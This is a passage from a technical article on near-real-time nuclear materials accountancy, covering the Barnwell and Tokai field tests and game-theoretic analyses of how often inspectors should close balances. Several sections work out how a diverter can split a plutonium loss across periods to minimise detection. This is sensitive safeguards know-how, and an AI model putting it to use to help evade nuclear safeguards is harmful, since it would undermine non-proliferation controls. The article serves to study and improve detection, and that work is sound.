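The Karlsruhe workshop did its calculations for a hypothetical plant. Tests in real equipment can check such calculations. Producing a balance every hour shows only that the instruments and computers can keep up, while removing a known quantity of material shows whether the balances reveal a loss. Safeguards also depend on people investigating an alarm and settling its cause before the deadline, but there is much less evidence about how well they do this.

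### Hourly balances at Barnwell

The best evidence on known losses comes from the Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant in South Carolina, a commercial plant designed to reprocess five tonnes of spent fuel a day. A presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, so the operator, Allied-General Nuclear Services, used the plant for safeguards research until it closed in 1983. The company reported the results in *Can a Safeguards Accountancy System Really Detect an Unauthorized Removal?* (1982). At full capacity, each six-monthly balance would have covered 7,500 kg of plutonium, with a limit of error of 38 kg, or almost five significant quantities.

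Between 1977 and 1979, staff ran nearly 500 tonnes of natural uranium through the whole separation line and learned to keep the book stock up to date. A funding cut in 1980 led them to devise the "minirun", which used only the section meant for purifying plutonium. That section had four pulsed columns, a wash column, an evaporator and seven tanks. Staff used uranium solution in place of plutonium, measured the product and pumped it back to the start as feed. Apart from waste and samples, nothing was supposed to leave the loop, so they knew how much uranium it actually contained.

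Allied-General ran seven miniruns in 1980 and 1981, each running day and night for a week. Each started with 400–500 kg of uranium, and their combined throughput was more than 6,000 kg. The computer estimated the inventory every hour, more than 1,400 times in all. The designers had ruled out special samples and interruptions to production, so the estimates used whatever process readings were available, even if some were several hours old.

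Ordinary process instruments were not accurate enough for this job on their own. *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP* (Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues, 1982) reports that the plant's pressure transmitters had a stated accuracy of only 5–10%, which an automatic calibration system improved to 0.2%.

The columns remained the weak point. After four of the runs, staff drained the columns and measured what came out. The computer's estimates of the total were all too low, by 1% to 35%. With about 40 kg of uranium in the columns, a 35% error is 14 kg. The error would cancel if it were the same at both closings, but it varied widely from run to run.

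### Removing uranium on purpose

Teams from Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two American national laboratories, played the part of inspectors. Cobb, Dayem and Baker (1981), in *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant*, describe the first five runs. The first two served for debugging and for collecting baseline data. In the next three, staff took uranium out:

| Run | Sudden removals | Slow removals |
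|---|---|---|
| 3 (July 1980) | 17, of 0.25–5 kg | 4, at 0.2–0.6 kg an hour for 16 hours |
| 4 (September 1980) | 3, of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 kg | 2, at 0.5 kg an hour for about 12 hours |
| 5 (November 1980) | 1, of 0.25 kg | 1, at 0.85 kg an hour |

Everyone knew the timing in the third run. In the fourth, the accounting staff did not.

In one series, staff took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg from a storage tank. The first two removals raised strong alarms, and the analysts estimated them at 6.0 and 3.1 kg. The other three raised none. Allied-General nevertheless says that removals were detectable in the data "in virtually all cases". Both could be true, since an analyst who knows when a removal took place may see a small step in the data that an automatic test misses.

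Slow removals were easier to see in a running total of successive balances. During the fourth run, the total for the columns rose three times within 100 hours, and each rise produced strong alarms. Two of the rises came from planned removals, and the third came from uranium escaping rapidly into an unmeasured waste stream. The running total alone could not show whether the uranium had been stolen or lost to waste.

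The fifth run showed the value of having more than one way to measure the same flow. A flowmeter had problems, so the analysts calculated the feed from how fast the supply tank's level fell. They estimated a loss of 24 kg, and the operator's records later showed that staff had removed 21 kg over about 25 hours.

### The "black hat" test

In the last minirun, in August 1981, the plant's operations staff tried to remove uranium without being caught. They had to take at least 8 kg within an 80-hour period, but could choose any place and method. The safeguards staff then had to find out how much was gone and where it had left the process.

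The staff first compared the balances before and after the period and found 16.4 kg missing. About 2.4 kg of that had probably gone into waste, leaving 14 kg. The running total gave a smaller loss. It rose steadily by 147 grams an hour, or about 100 grams an hour after the staff allowed for waste, which came to 8 kg over 80 hours. They therefore estimated the loss at 8–14 kg.

To locate the apparent loss, they calculated a separate balance for each column. Two of these balances drifted together, as happens when one column releases material into the next. The staff then balanced the section between the last column and the product tank, where uranium seemed to be disappearing at about 200 grams an hour. The same calculation on data from before the test gave roughly 100 grams an hour, which they attributed to measurement bias. The rest looked like a removal and added up to about 10 kg.

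The safeguards staff concluded that their colleagues had bled off 8–14 kg somewhere between the last column and the product tank. The operations staff said they had taken 9.1 kg from the evaporator's outlet pipe. The analysts' only mistake was to infer that someone had put about 2 kg back.

The result is impressive because 9.1 kg was only about 2% of the uranium that would have passed through in 80 hours at the usual rate. However, the safeguards staff knew in advance that at least 8 kg would be removed, and when. An inspector in a working plant would have to decide whether anything was missing, and the test could not show how often the same analysis would have raised a false alarm. The bias was also as large as the removal, and the staff could subtract it only because they had data from before the removal began. They would not have had that data if the removal had started on the first day.

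Nobody falsified any data, either. Allied-General notes that the visiting laboratories made little attempt to verify what the operator gave them.

### How large a loss had to be

Dayem and colleagues calculated the loss that the system would have an even chance of detecting within one day, at a false-alarm probability of 2.5%:

| Part of the process | Uranium present | Daily flow | Loss with a 50% chance of detection |
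|---|---|---|---|
| One storage tank | 60 kg | None | 4 kg |
| Four columns | 40–45 kg | 144 kg | 12 kg |
| Columns, evaporator and product tanks | 95–100 kg | 144 kg | 18 kg |

They concluded that these sensitivities generally fell short of international goals. The formula for a single balance gives a 26% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from the columns and a 14% chance of detecting the same loss from the larger area.

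The comparison may be too harsh, because Barnwell at full capacity would have handled about 50 kg of plutonium a day, roughly a third of the uranium flow in the miniruns. Most of the uncertainty came from measuring what flowed in and out, so with the same percentage errors the 12 kg figure would fall to about 4 kg. But the calculation covers only one day and one section of the plant.

Slow losses appear much harder to detect. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) modelled the four columns over 19 balance periods of five hours each. The standard deviation was 8 kg for one period but 81 kg for all 95 hours, mainly because the model assumed a 14% systematic error in the feed concentration. To have a 95% chance of being detected, a loss spread evenly over the 19 periods would have had to total about 40 times the standard deviation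 of a single balance, or roughly 320 kg. That is more than half the uranium passing through.

The safeguards staff could find 9.1 kg in the black hat test because they had better instruments in the seventh run and concentrated on one suspect section. Most importantly, they could compare two periods and subtract the bias, whereas in Beedgen's calculation the bias builds up for as long as the loss does. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could detect a loss already under way when measurements begin.

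### From the Tokai field test to routine use

NRTA was tried with real plutonium at Tokai, Japan's first reprocessing plant, which could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Shortly after the plant opened, the United States convened the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment (TASTEX) to help the IAEA develop safeguards methods for it.

In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) concluded from a feasibility study that the proposed NRTA scheme would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness. They reached this conclusion before widening the work to include field tests in the plant, procedures for IAEA verification, and the stores for spent fuel and product. In *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983) reported that researchers were still looking for an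 acceptable way to allow for the plutonium in the extraction equipment.

Regular use took most of another decade to begin. According to Ehinger and Johnson, specialists had studied NRTA at Tokai since 1978, but the IAEA implemented it only in 1991. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* gives a starting date of late 1990, probably for the same plant, since Johnson co-wrote both works.

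Meanwhile, the IAEA had found that it did not understand the plant's operations well enough and that the builders had not treated safeguards as a priority. Its 1987 improvement plan began with 28 needs. Adding measuring equipment to a finished plant was difficult, and some early attempts were unusable.

Once in use, NRTA let inspectors assess the monthly MUF more quickly. Ehinger and Johnson add that the software was hard for inspectors to use and the results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. They call the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors a major problem. If an operator states a standard deviation of 4 kg when the true value is 6 kg, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate will have a rate of 14%.

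### What the four JNC-1 dates refer to

An IAEA account gives a later date for Tokai. Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, lists the introduction of NRTA at four facilities that handle plutonium or mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides:

| Facility | What it does | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium Fuel Production Facility | Makes MOX fuel | 1999 |
| Tokai Reprocessing Plant | Separates plutonium from spent fuel | 2000 |
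| Plutonium Fuel Facility | Makes MOX fuel and does research | 2007 |
| Plutonium Conversion Development Facility | Turns plutonium solution into MOX powder | 2014 |

The dates given for Tokai differ by nine or ten years, probably because the software changed. Richet, Howell and colleagues report that the IAEA introduced NRTA at Japanese MOX facilities in the mid-1990s, using a program that soon became obsolete. The agency decided to replace it in 1997, and in 1999 its own staff redesigned the software for two of the MOX facilities. The new system could run complex calculations specific to Tokai, including allowances for errors in calibrating the tanks. The 1999 and 2000 dates are therefore most likely when the new system was introduced, not when NRTA was first used. It is still unclear why Richet lists only one MOX fuel plant for 1999 and dates the other to 2007.

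Preparation for near-real-time accounting at the fuel production plant had begun at least nine years before the date Richet gives for it. In *Systems Work for PFPF Near-Real-Time Accounting*, Pillay, Picard and colleagues (1990) used simulated data to study accounting at the plant.

Tokai's experience is also limited because the plant stopped reprocessing in 2007, so the IAEA used NRTA on the running process for at most about 17 years. Kato, Shimizu and colleagues explain in *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* that inspectors verified interim inventories on fixed days before September 2004. That month, three months after drawing its broader conclusion for Japan, the IAEA began moving to random dates.

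### Rokkasho and other large plants

Rokkasho's planned capacity of 800 tonnes a year is eight times Tokai's. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists from five countries discussed how to safeguard such plants. They recommended NRTA but said it needed more accurate measurements.

Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone had always recognised that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant of this size. The IAEA therefore added other checks to the balances, such as random samples and visits at short notice, to confirm that the plant was operating as declared. The safeguards equipment includes more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

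During commissioning, staff found a fault that could have biased every balance. It affected the input tank, where the operator first measures the dissolved fuel accurately. The Japanese had built an exact copy of this tank to study how it behaved, but air from the dip tubes was still collecting under protective sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. If the spent fuel contains 1% plutonium, a constant 0.5% error in measuring that tank would amount to 40 kg of plutonium a year.

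Calibrating the tanks was also slow. Just under 100 tanks mattered for safeguards, and inspectors followed three complete calibrations of the most important ones. In 2009, Ehinger and Johnson still described the system's success as "anticipated". Their account is good evidence of what it takes to prepare a large plant for NRTA, but it contains no test of whether the finished system would detect a loss.

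Some operators adopted frequent balances for their own reasons. *Overview of an Automated, Near Realtime Materials Accounting System* (Clark, 1987) describes a system at Savannah River, an American weapons-material site outside IAEA inspection. The system divided the work into 18 areas and calculated a balance for an area whenever a batch completed a step there. Because the batches were small, balances were frequent even without a fixed timetable.

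In *The Development of Near Real Time Materials Accountancy within the UK Safeguards Research Programme*, Patrick (1988) reports that NRTA considerably benefited the operator of Britain's Dounreay plant, which reprocessed fuel from fast reactors. British Nuclear Fuels chose it for THORP, its large plant at Sellafield, because so much plutonium would be in process at once. In *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*, Foulkes writes that the company wanted NRTA mainly for its own accounting and control, but expected it to also give inspectors short-term assurance against diversion.

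Jones, who worked for BNFL, goes further in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL* and calls the method "vastly superior" to conventional accountancy. He claims that it detects sudden losses faster and with higher probability, and that it controls slow losses and systematic errors much better. The Barnwell results support him on sudden losses of a few kilograms, but Beedgen's calculation casts doubt on whether frequent balances control slow losses unless staff can also measure the bias.

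### What happened after an alarm

The laboratories visiting Barnwell wanted highly accurate measurements, which took too long. The operators had faster process data, but before the tests began they hesitated to share it because they feared that inspectors would misread it and raise false alarms. Allied-General resolved this with programs that compared each process instrument with occasional samples and more precise measurements. Inspectors could then see how much to trust a reading, and the operators gained confidence in their instruments.

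The sixth minirun, in May 1981, produced a well-documented false alarm. Beedgen applied four statistical tests to its 19 five-hour balances, with a false-alarm probability of 5%. Three raised no alarm. The fourth raised one in the eighth period, but it pointed to a gain of uranium, which suggested a measurement problem. A failure in the measurement system had in fact left one column reading zero for about 60 hours.

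Beedgen replaced the zeros with the last good reading, averaged the inventory over five-hour periods, and assumed a larger measurement error. The alarm disappeared, but the larger error allowance also makes real losses harder to detect. The explanation came six years after the run. An inspector with a one-month deadline would have needed the instrument records at once.

A discrepancy can also reveal plutonium that nobody is measuring. At the Karlsruhe pilot plant, IAEA inspectors learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which removed small particles of undissolved fuel. The plutonium in those particles was missing from the measured input but still passed through the plant into the waste. Ehinger and Johnson say that it contributed to the MUF, though nobody could establish exactly how much. At Tokai, past differences between the plutonium declared by reactor operators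 and the plutonium measured at the plant included a bias specific to each type of reactor. Finding these explanations required knowledge of the plant as well as statistics. Ehinger and Johnson do not say how many alarms NRTA produced at Tokai or how long each took to resolve, so we cannot tell from their account whether follow-up met the one-month goal.

Even a plausible explanation for a discrepancy may not satisfy an inspectorate that distrusts the accounts. Accountancy Age's *Accounting at Sellafield attacked over ‘lost’ plutonium* reports that auditors found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at the British site. The UK Atomic Energy Authority blamed measurement uncertainty and said there was no evidence of a real loss. The European Commission still warned that the site's accounting and reporting procedures were not good enough to ensure that the material was used only for peaceful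 purposes. The figure covers all of Sellafield, so it can't be used to assess NRTA at THORP specifically.

After Tokai closed, its operator could recover some of the material left in the equipment. The plant had reprocessed 1,140 tonnes of fuel by 2007, when it stopped for work on earthquake resistance. Stricter safety rules after the Fukushima accident led the operator to decide in 2014 not to restart it, and decommissioning began in 2018. Between June 2022 and February 2024, staff flushed out the remaining uranium and plutonium in stages.

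In the first stage, the operator dissolved fuel powder left around the shearing machine, and each month calculated an interim MUF and reported it to the IAEA and the Japanese regulator. The usual way of estimating the inventory no longer worked well, because concentrations now differed from one end of the process to the other. In normal operation, solution had flowed day and night at a fairly even concentration. Kato and colleagues report that the operator added a sampling point to correct the estimate.

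The operator also recalculated the cumulative MUF since the plant opened. Kato, Shirafuji and colleagues (2024), in *The effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process*, report that the later stages of the flush-out improved this figure and allowed less frequent inspections. Part of the material missing from the balances had probably been inside the plant.

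## Why closing more often can lower the chance of detection

If inspectors test each balance separately, closing more often can make slow losses harder to detect, although Jones expected frequent balances to control them much better than conventional accountancy does. In *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) compared one balance for a whole year with several shorter balances, each with its own test, keeping the total loss and the yearly false-alarm probability the same. They proved that the single balance always has the higher guaranteed detection probability, which is the probability of detecting the loss pattern that is hardest to detect.

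Closing more often can lower the chance of detection even though it gives the inspector more data. Every extra closing adds a test and another chance of a false alarm, so the inspector has to set a stricter threshold for each test. The diverter can also split the loss so that very little goes missing in any one period.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose inspectors test a balance every month and set each test to have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is missing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). With weekly tests it is 93%, and inspectors would face a false alarm about every 20 weeks on average.

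To keep the yearly false-alarm probability at α with n independent tests, inspectors have to reduce the probability for each test to

α per test = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

The table shows how much stricter the tests become. The thresholds are multiples of the standard deviation of the balance under test.

| Tests a year | Chance of a false alarm in the year at 5% per test | False-alarm probability per test that keeps the year at 5% | Threshold |
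|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64σ |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 1.95σ |
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% | 2.23σ |
| 12 | 46% | 0.43% | 2.63σ |
| 52 | 93% | 0.10% | 3.09σ |

Successive values of MUF are not independent, because each interim inventory appears in two of them. Avenhaus and Frick removed this link with a method that the statistician K. B. Stewart had proposed. Each new period starts from a weighted average of the book stock and the stock found:

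Starting stock = w × book stock + (1 − w) × stock found

The weight w is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the inventory measurement divided by the sum of the variances of the inventory and the book stock, so the less certain figure gets less weight. In the model reprocessing plant, if systematic errors did not carry over from one period to the next, w would be 28% after the first five days. The average would then have a standard deviation of 1.8 kg, compared with 2.1 kg for the inventory alone.

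The balances calculated from these starting stocks are independent if the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. They also partly reflect earlier losses. If 10 kg disappeared in the first period without causing an alarm, the starting stock for the second period would still include 2.8 kg of it, so the second test could still detect part of the loss.

### What happens when the diverter splits the loss

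Avenhaus and Frick illustrated their result with a plant where the errors in a year's receipts and shipments had a standard deviation of about 8 kg. The error in each inventory was about 0.1 kg, small enough to ignore here. Random errors partly cancel over a longer period, so one month's balance has a standard deviation of 8/√12, or about 2.3 kg, much more than one twelfth of 8 kg.

This works in the diverter's favour. If someone removes 32 kg evenly over the year, the loss is four times the standard deviation of the yearly balance. In a monthly balance only 2.7 kg is missing, which is 1.2 times the standard deviation, and in a weekly balance the ratio falls to 0.56. With n balances, the chance that at least one test raises an alarm is

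Detection probability = 1 − [Φ(z − M/(σ√n))]^n

where M is the total loss, σ the standard deviation of the yearly balance and z the multiplier in the last column of the table above. For a loss of 32 kg and a yearly false-alarm probability of 5%, the formula gives:

| Balances a year | Loss in each period | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 kg | 99% |
| 2 | 16 kg | 97% |
| 4 | 8 kg | 88% |
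| 12 | 2.7 kg | 59% |
| 52 | 0.6 kg | 25% |

An even split is the diverter's best choice here because all the periods have the same measurement error. The figures are therefore guaranteed detection probabilities.

Without the splitting, the stricter thresholds would lower the chance of detection only slightly. If the diverter took all 32 kg in one month, that month's loss would be about 14 times the standard deviation, and the test would almost certainly detect it.

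Inspectors could also leave the thresholds unchanged, with a 5% false-alarm probability in every monthly test. They would then detect the evenly spread 32 kg loss with 99% probability, as with the yearly balance, but they would have a 46% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing was diverted. A yearly test with the same 46% false-alarm probability would miss such a loss less than once in 10,000 times.

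Avenhaus and Frick expected cost to limit nuclear plants to two to four safeguards inventories a year. In their example, the loss of statistical power over that range is moderate. NRTA makes dozens of closings a year affordable, but the loss becomes severe at that frequency if each balance is tested separately.

### What the 1974 proof assumes

In the first part of their study, published in January 1974, Avenhaus and Frick modeled the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspector chooses how to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests, and the diverter chooses how to divide the loss among the periods. They showed that the inspector's best thresholds depend on the permitted false-alarm probability but not on the size of the loss, so inspectors can set them without guessing how much a diverter wants to take.

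The second part, published that November, contains the proof that one balance is better than several. The proof assumes that the diverter takes at least the amount M during the year, and that the inspector keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below α. It also assumes that measurement errors are normal and independent, that the inspector knows their size, and that dividing the year into shorter periods does not change the total uncertainty of the receipts and shipments. Finally, it assumes that the inspector cares only about the chance of an alarm at some point in the year.

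Avenhaus and Frick let the inspector use the best thresholds and then chose one particular split, in which each balance shows a share of the loss roughly in proportion to its variance. Separate tests have a lower detection probability against this split than the single balance does. Their detection probability can be no higher against the diverter's best split, so the result holds in general, and Avenhaus and Frick did not have to find that split for every plant.

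The theorem compares one balance with several, so it does not establish that four balances are always better than twelve. Avenhaus and Frick could prove that the detection probability declines steadily with the number of balances only in special cases, such as a plant with perfect inventory measurements and equal errors in every period. Their numerical calculations suggested that the decline is general. They also showed that if each inventory has the same nonzero error, the detection probability falls to α as the number of periods grows, so an inspector who closes often enough is no more likely to raise an alarm when M is missing than when nothing is.

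The fixed false-alarm probability is the assumption most open to challenge. Avenhaus and Frick explained that it had to stay below an agreed value for political reasons. In their model the operator loses nothing from a false alarm, since a follow-up investigation is expected to clear it up. If investigations really were so little trouble, inspectors could tolerate more alarms and keep their thresholds low. Chip inspectors may be able to do this if they can settle an alarm by looking for a few serial numbers, but inspectors who have to ask for a plutonium plant to be flushed out cannot.

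Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, gave false alarms a cost and let the operator decide whether to divert at all. Say that a successful diversion is worth 1 to the operator, that a detected diversion costs b, and that a false alarm costs an honest operator h. Diversion stops paying when

Detection probability > (1 + hα)/(1 + b)

With b = 1, h = 0.2 and α = 5%, inspectors need a detection probability above 50.5% to deter the operator. Monthly balances would still deter the operator from taking 32 kg evenly over the year, but weekly balances would not. If the operator's loss from detection were four times the gain from success, a probability just above 20% would be enough, and even weekly balances would deter. How much the lost power matters therefore depends on the penalty. Avenhaus and Frick had left such values out of their analysis partly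 because agreement on them was impossible.

### Why the overall balance is the best test against the worst pattern

The 1974 theorem applies to inspectors who test each balance separately, so it leaves open whether they could do better by combining the interim balances in another way. Avenhaus and Jaech settled this in 1981 by showing that no test based on the individual balances has a higher guaranteed detection probability than a test of their sum, as Avenhaus and colleagues explain in their study of the model plant.

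The sum contains none of the interim inventories. Writing I for the stock found and D for receipts minus shipments, two periods give

MUF₁ + MUF₂ = (I₀ + D₁ − I₁) + (I₁ + D₂ − I₂) = I₀ + D₁ + D₂ − I₂

The middle inventory I₁ cancels, as does every interim inventory in a longer sequence, so the sum is the balance for the whole year. An inspector who wants the highest guaranteed detection probability should test that balance and ignore the interim inventories.

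The proof first assumes that the inspector knows how the diverter will split the loss. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the most powerful test for that case. The test uses a weighted sum of the individual balances, with weights that depend on the loss pattern and on how the measurement errors are related.

The diverter can make this knowledge useless by splitting the loss so that each period's share is proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total MUF. This covariance measures how much the period contributes to the uncertainty of the total. The most powerful test against this split weights every period's MUF equally, so it is the plain sum, which is the overall balance.

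The diverter can't do any better against the overall balance by choosing another split, because the amounts still add up to M. The two choices therefore form what game theorists call a saddle point, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The guaranteed detection probability is

Φ(M/σ_total − z)

where σ_total is the standard deviation of the overall balance and z is the multiplier for a single test.

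This theorem holds even when the balances are not independent because they share inventories or have systematic errors that persist all year, as long as inspectors know how large those errors are. It still assumes normally distributed errors, a fixed total loss and genuine data from the operator. Reliable error figures can be hard to get, as the IAEA found at Tokai.

In the model plant, the worst loss pattern over 60 five-day periods is almost perfectly even. The first and last periods each carry about 1% more loss than the others because each shares an inventory with only one neighbouring period. An even loss is hard to see because it looks like a constant measurement bias. If an input tank always reads 1% too high, the books show slightly too much plutonium in every period, as they would if someone were removing a little each time.

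When systematic errors persist, the standard deviation over all 60 periods is 154 kg, and a loss must be about 508 kg for the overall balance to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Under the theorem, no other analysis of the same balances can guarantee a better result.

Better measurements can improve detection. With recalibration after every period and negligible systematic error in the inventories, the loss that can be detected with 95% probability falls to about 68 kg. Frequent closing may be worthwhile for this reason alone if it prompts recalibration. The 1974 theorem does not cover this benefit because it assumes that dividing the year leaves the total measurement uncertainty unchanged.

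### Two periods in the model plant

Avenhaus and colleagues work through the smallest case, two successive five-day periods. In one period, σ is 4 kg, and a loss must be 13.2 kg to have a 95% chance of detection. Over both periods together, σ is 6.0 kg.

The two balances have a correlation of 0.13 because systematic errors push both in the same direction, which slightly outweighs the opposite effect of the shared inventory. If the balances were independent, σ would be 5.7 kg. The overall balance has a 95% chance of detecting a total loss of 19.89 kg, or just under 10 kg per period.

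Suppose inspectors instead test the two periods separately. Because systematic errors in this example persist from one period to the next, they make the tests independent by subtracting 13% of the first MUF from the second. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%, they allow each test a probability of about 2.5%, which raises the threshold for the first balance from 6.6 to 7.8 kg.

If the diverter takes 9.9 kg in each period, the first test has a 70% chance of detecting the loss. The second has only a 59% chance, because the subtraction also removes part of the signal and leaves 8.6 kg visible. The chance that both tests miss is 0.30 × 0.41, or 12%, so the detection probability is 88%. The diverter could lower this by less than one percentage point with a slightly uneven split.

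Inspectors could also test the running total, first MUF₁ and then MUF₁ + MUF₂. These two figures have a correlation of 0.75, so false alarms in the two tests tend to occur together. Each test can then have a false-alarm probability of 3.2% without taking the overall probability above 5%. The table compares the three procedures for a loss of 19.89 kg.

| Procedure | Loss split evenly | Whole loss in the second period |
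|---|---|---|
| One test of the overall balance | 95% | 95% |
| Separate tests of the transformed balances | 88% | 99.9% |
| Running total, tested after each period | 94% | 93% |

Separate tests are more likely than the overall balance to detect a loss if the diverter takes everything at once, but less likely if the diverter splits the loss. The guaranteed detection probability is 95% for the overall balance, 93% for the running total and 88% for separate tests.

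The overall balance produces no result until the tenth working day. If the loss is split evenly, separate tests have a 70% chance of an alarm after five days, and the running total has a 74% chance. Compared with the overall balance, the running total lowers the guaranteed detection probability by about two percentage points but often gives the alarm in half the time. Two periods are too few to tell whether this trade-off holds with dozens.

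### What the theorems leave out

In both theorems, an alarm at the end of the year counts as much as one in January, which an inspector with a one-month deadline cannot accept.

The theorems also cover only the worst pattern, and a diverter may have good reasons to choose another. Under the worst pattern in the model plant, someone must remove material in every five-day period for 300 working days. Each removal is another chance for cameras or guards to detect the diversion. Someone who needs the plutonium quickly, or who has access to it only once, would take it in fewer, larger amounts.

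With the measurement errors in Avenhaus and Frick's example, a yearly balance has a 26% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, however the diverter spreads it over the year. Separate monthly tests have an 11% chance if the loss is even, but an 81% chance if the diverter takes all 8 kg within one month. Most of those alarms would come at the end of that month. The yearly balance therefore has the higher guaranteed detection probability, but an inspector who considers a sudden theft much more likely than a year of small removals could reasonably prefer the monthly tests.

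Interim data are also valuable whenever the loss differs from the worst pattern, because inspectors can compare periods with and without a loss and separate the loss from a constant bias, much as the Barnwell staff did. If 30 kg were removed from the model plant evenly over 40 of the 60 periods, a test designed for that pattern would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the loss, whereas the overall balance would have a 7% chance. Inspectors can't count on the higher figure because they don't know the pattern in advance, but the difference shows how much information they would lose by discarding the interim inventories.

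A diverter can also learn from interim balances. Avenhaus and Zamir confirmed that testing the overall balance is the inspector's equilibrium strategy when timing does not matter and the operator fixes the whole diversion plan in advance. They then considered a version in which early detection has value and the operator can abandon a diversion after seeing a high interim MUF. The resulting equations could be solved only numerically. In this version, a high interim MUF might stop a diversion even if it is below the alarm threshold, a benefit that the detection probability does not include.

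Avenhaus and Frick had already calculated the expected detection time under two definitions, one of which counts an undetected loss as if inspectors had found it one balance period after the end of the year. Under both, the expected time was shortest at an intermediate number of balances. Closing more often allows an earlier alarm, but beyond some point it makes an alarm so unlikely that the expected detection time rises.

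For the evenly spread loss of 32 kg, counting undetected losses in this way gives an expected detection time of just over 12 months with one balance a year. It falls to about 7 months with three or four balances, then rises to almost 9 months with twelve and more than 10 with 52. Weekly closing with separate tests does worse than quarterly closing even though the definition favours frequent closing, since an undetected loss adds only a week with weekly balances but a full year with a yearly one.

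Avenhaus and Frick recommended first setting a minimum detection probability and then closing as many balances as it allows. In the 32 kg example, a minimum of 85% would allow four balances a year but not five.

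## How tests and schedules recover speed without losing all the power

Avenhaus and Frick recommended closing balances as often as a minimum detection probability allows, but that schedule does not always detect a loss fastest. For the evenly spread loss of 32 kg, a minimum of 95% allows only two balances a year. A minimum of 55% allows twelve, but the authority would do better to close fewer, because separate monthly tests have a longer expected detection time than quarterly ones.

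### Why the expected detection time falls and then rises

Each extra closing saves less time than the one before. Going from one balance a year to two brings the first result forward by six months and lowers the chance of detecting the 32 kg loss only from 99% to 97%. Going from 12 balances to 24 brings the first result forward by two weeks and lowers that chance from 59% to 40%.

The later rise comes almost entirely from losses that inspectors miss. Avenhaus and Frick also calculated the expected detection time when missed losses are excluded. By that measure, the 32 kg loss takes 12 months to detect with one balance a year, about 7 with two, 5.6 with six and 5.8 with 52. Weekly tests therefore raise alarms almost as early as tests every two months, but they detect only a quarter of such losses.

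Both definitions need a fixed year. For monitoring with no end date, statisticians use the average run length, the expected number of balances until an alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm probability, the average run length is 20 balances when nothing is missing. Inspectors want a long average run length when nothing is missing and a short one after a loss.

How quickly a test detects a loss depends on how the loss is spread over time. *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors* (Avenhaus and Spannagel, 1997) describes a test that compares each new inventory of a supposedly constant stock with the average of all earlier ones. Suppose an amount equal to the standard deviation of one inventory disappears in every period. With a 5% false-alarm probability per test, the chance of an alarm is 17% at the first closing and rises to 34%, 54%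 and 72% at the next three. If three times that amount disappears once, in the first period, the chance starts at 68% and falls to 34% and then 22%, because the reduced stock becomes part of the average.

Statistics alone cannot settle which of these losses matters more. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, wanted safeguards authorities to decide how much early detection is worth compared with more certain detection later, which loss patterns a test has to cover, and whether an alarm stops the plant. The first decision may matter less than it seems. In a game with two balance periods, he reported, how much worse early detection was for the diverter than late detection strongly affected how the diverter split the loss, but had almost no effect on the overall detection probability.

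### Testing for a change in the balances

A running total of MUF works badly in a plant with a persistent measurement bias, because the bias adds up along with any loss. A residual test first removes the part of each balance that earlier balances make predictable:

MUF residual = MUF found − MUF predicted from all earlier periods

The prediction assumes that nothing is missing and that any imbalance comes only from measurement error. It carries forward any steady bias, so if every balance so far has been about 2.5 kg too high, the next one probably will be too. It also corrects for error in the last inventory, which affects the next MUF in the opposite direction from how it affected the last one.

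In the model reprocessing plant, the systematic errors typically shift each five-day balance by 2.6 kg. After 20 periods, the average MUF estimates this bias to within about 0.2 kg. The standard deviation of a residual then approaches 2.5 kg, compared with 4 kg for the MUF itself.

Only a change in the average MUF remains visible. Suppose the bias is 2.5 kg and someone starts taking 1.25 kg in every period. The average MUF rises to 3.75 kg, and the residuals turn positive. But if the removals began with the first balance, the average has been 3.75 kg all along, so the prediction already includes the loss.

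Inspectors can test each residual separately or add them up. The statistician E. S. Page devised a common method of adding for industrial quality control. In its simplest form, the sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative. If five successive residuals are −4, −3, 1, 4 and 3 kg, an ordinary running total ends at 1 kg, while Page's sum ends at 8 kg. Citing simulations by Pike, Woods and Rose, Avenhaus explains that a long early stretch without losses can hide a later loss in an ordinary total, and that Page's test has the advantage of discarding the old data.

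A two-sided version also checks for a run of negative residuals, which appear when a loss stops, because the predictions are then too high. In the Karlsruhe workshop's simulations of 35 balances, which Gupta summarises, one case had a loss of about 30 kg over the first ten periods and relatively large transfer errors. A two-sided test on the sum of the residuals detected the loss with 99% probability, and a one-sided version with 10%. However, the two-sided test mostly relies on the diverter stopping.

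### Sixty balances in the model plant

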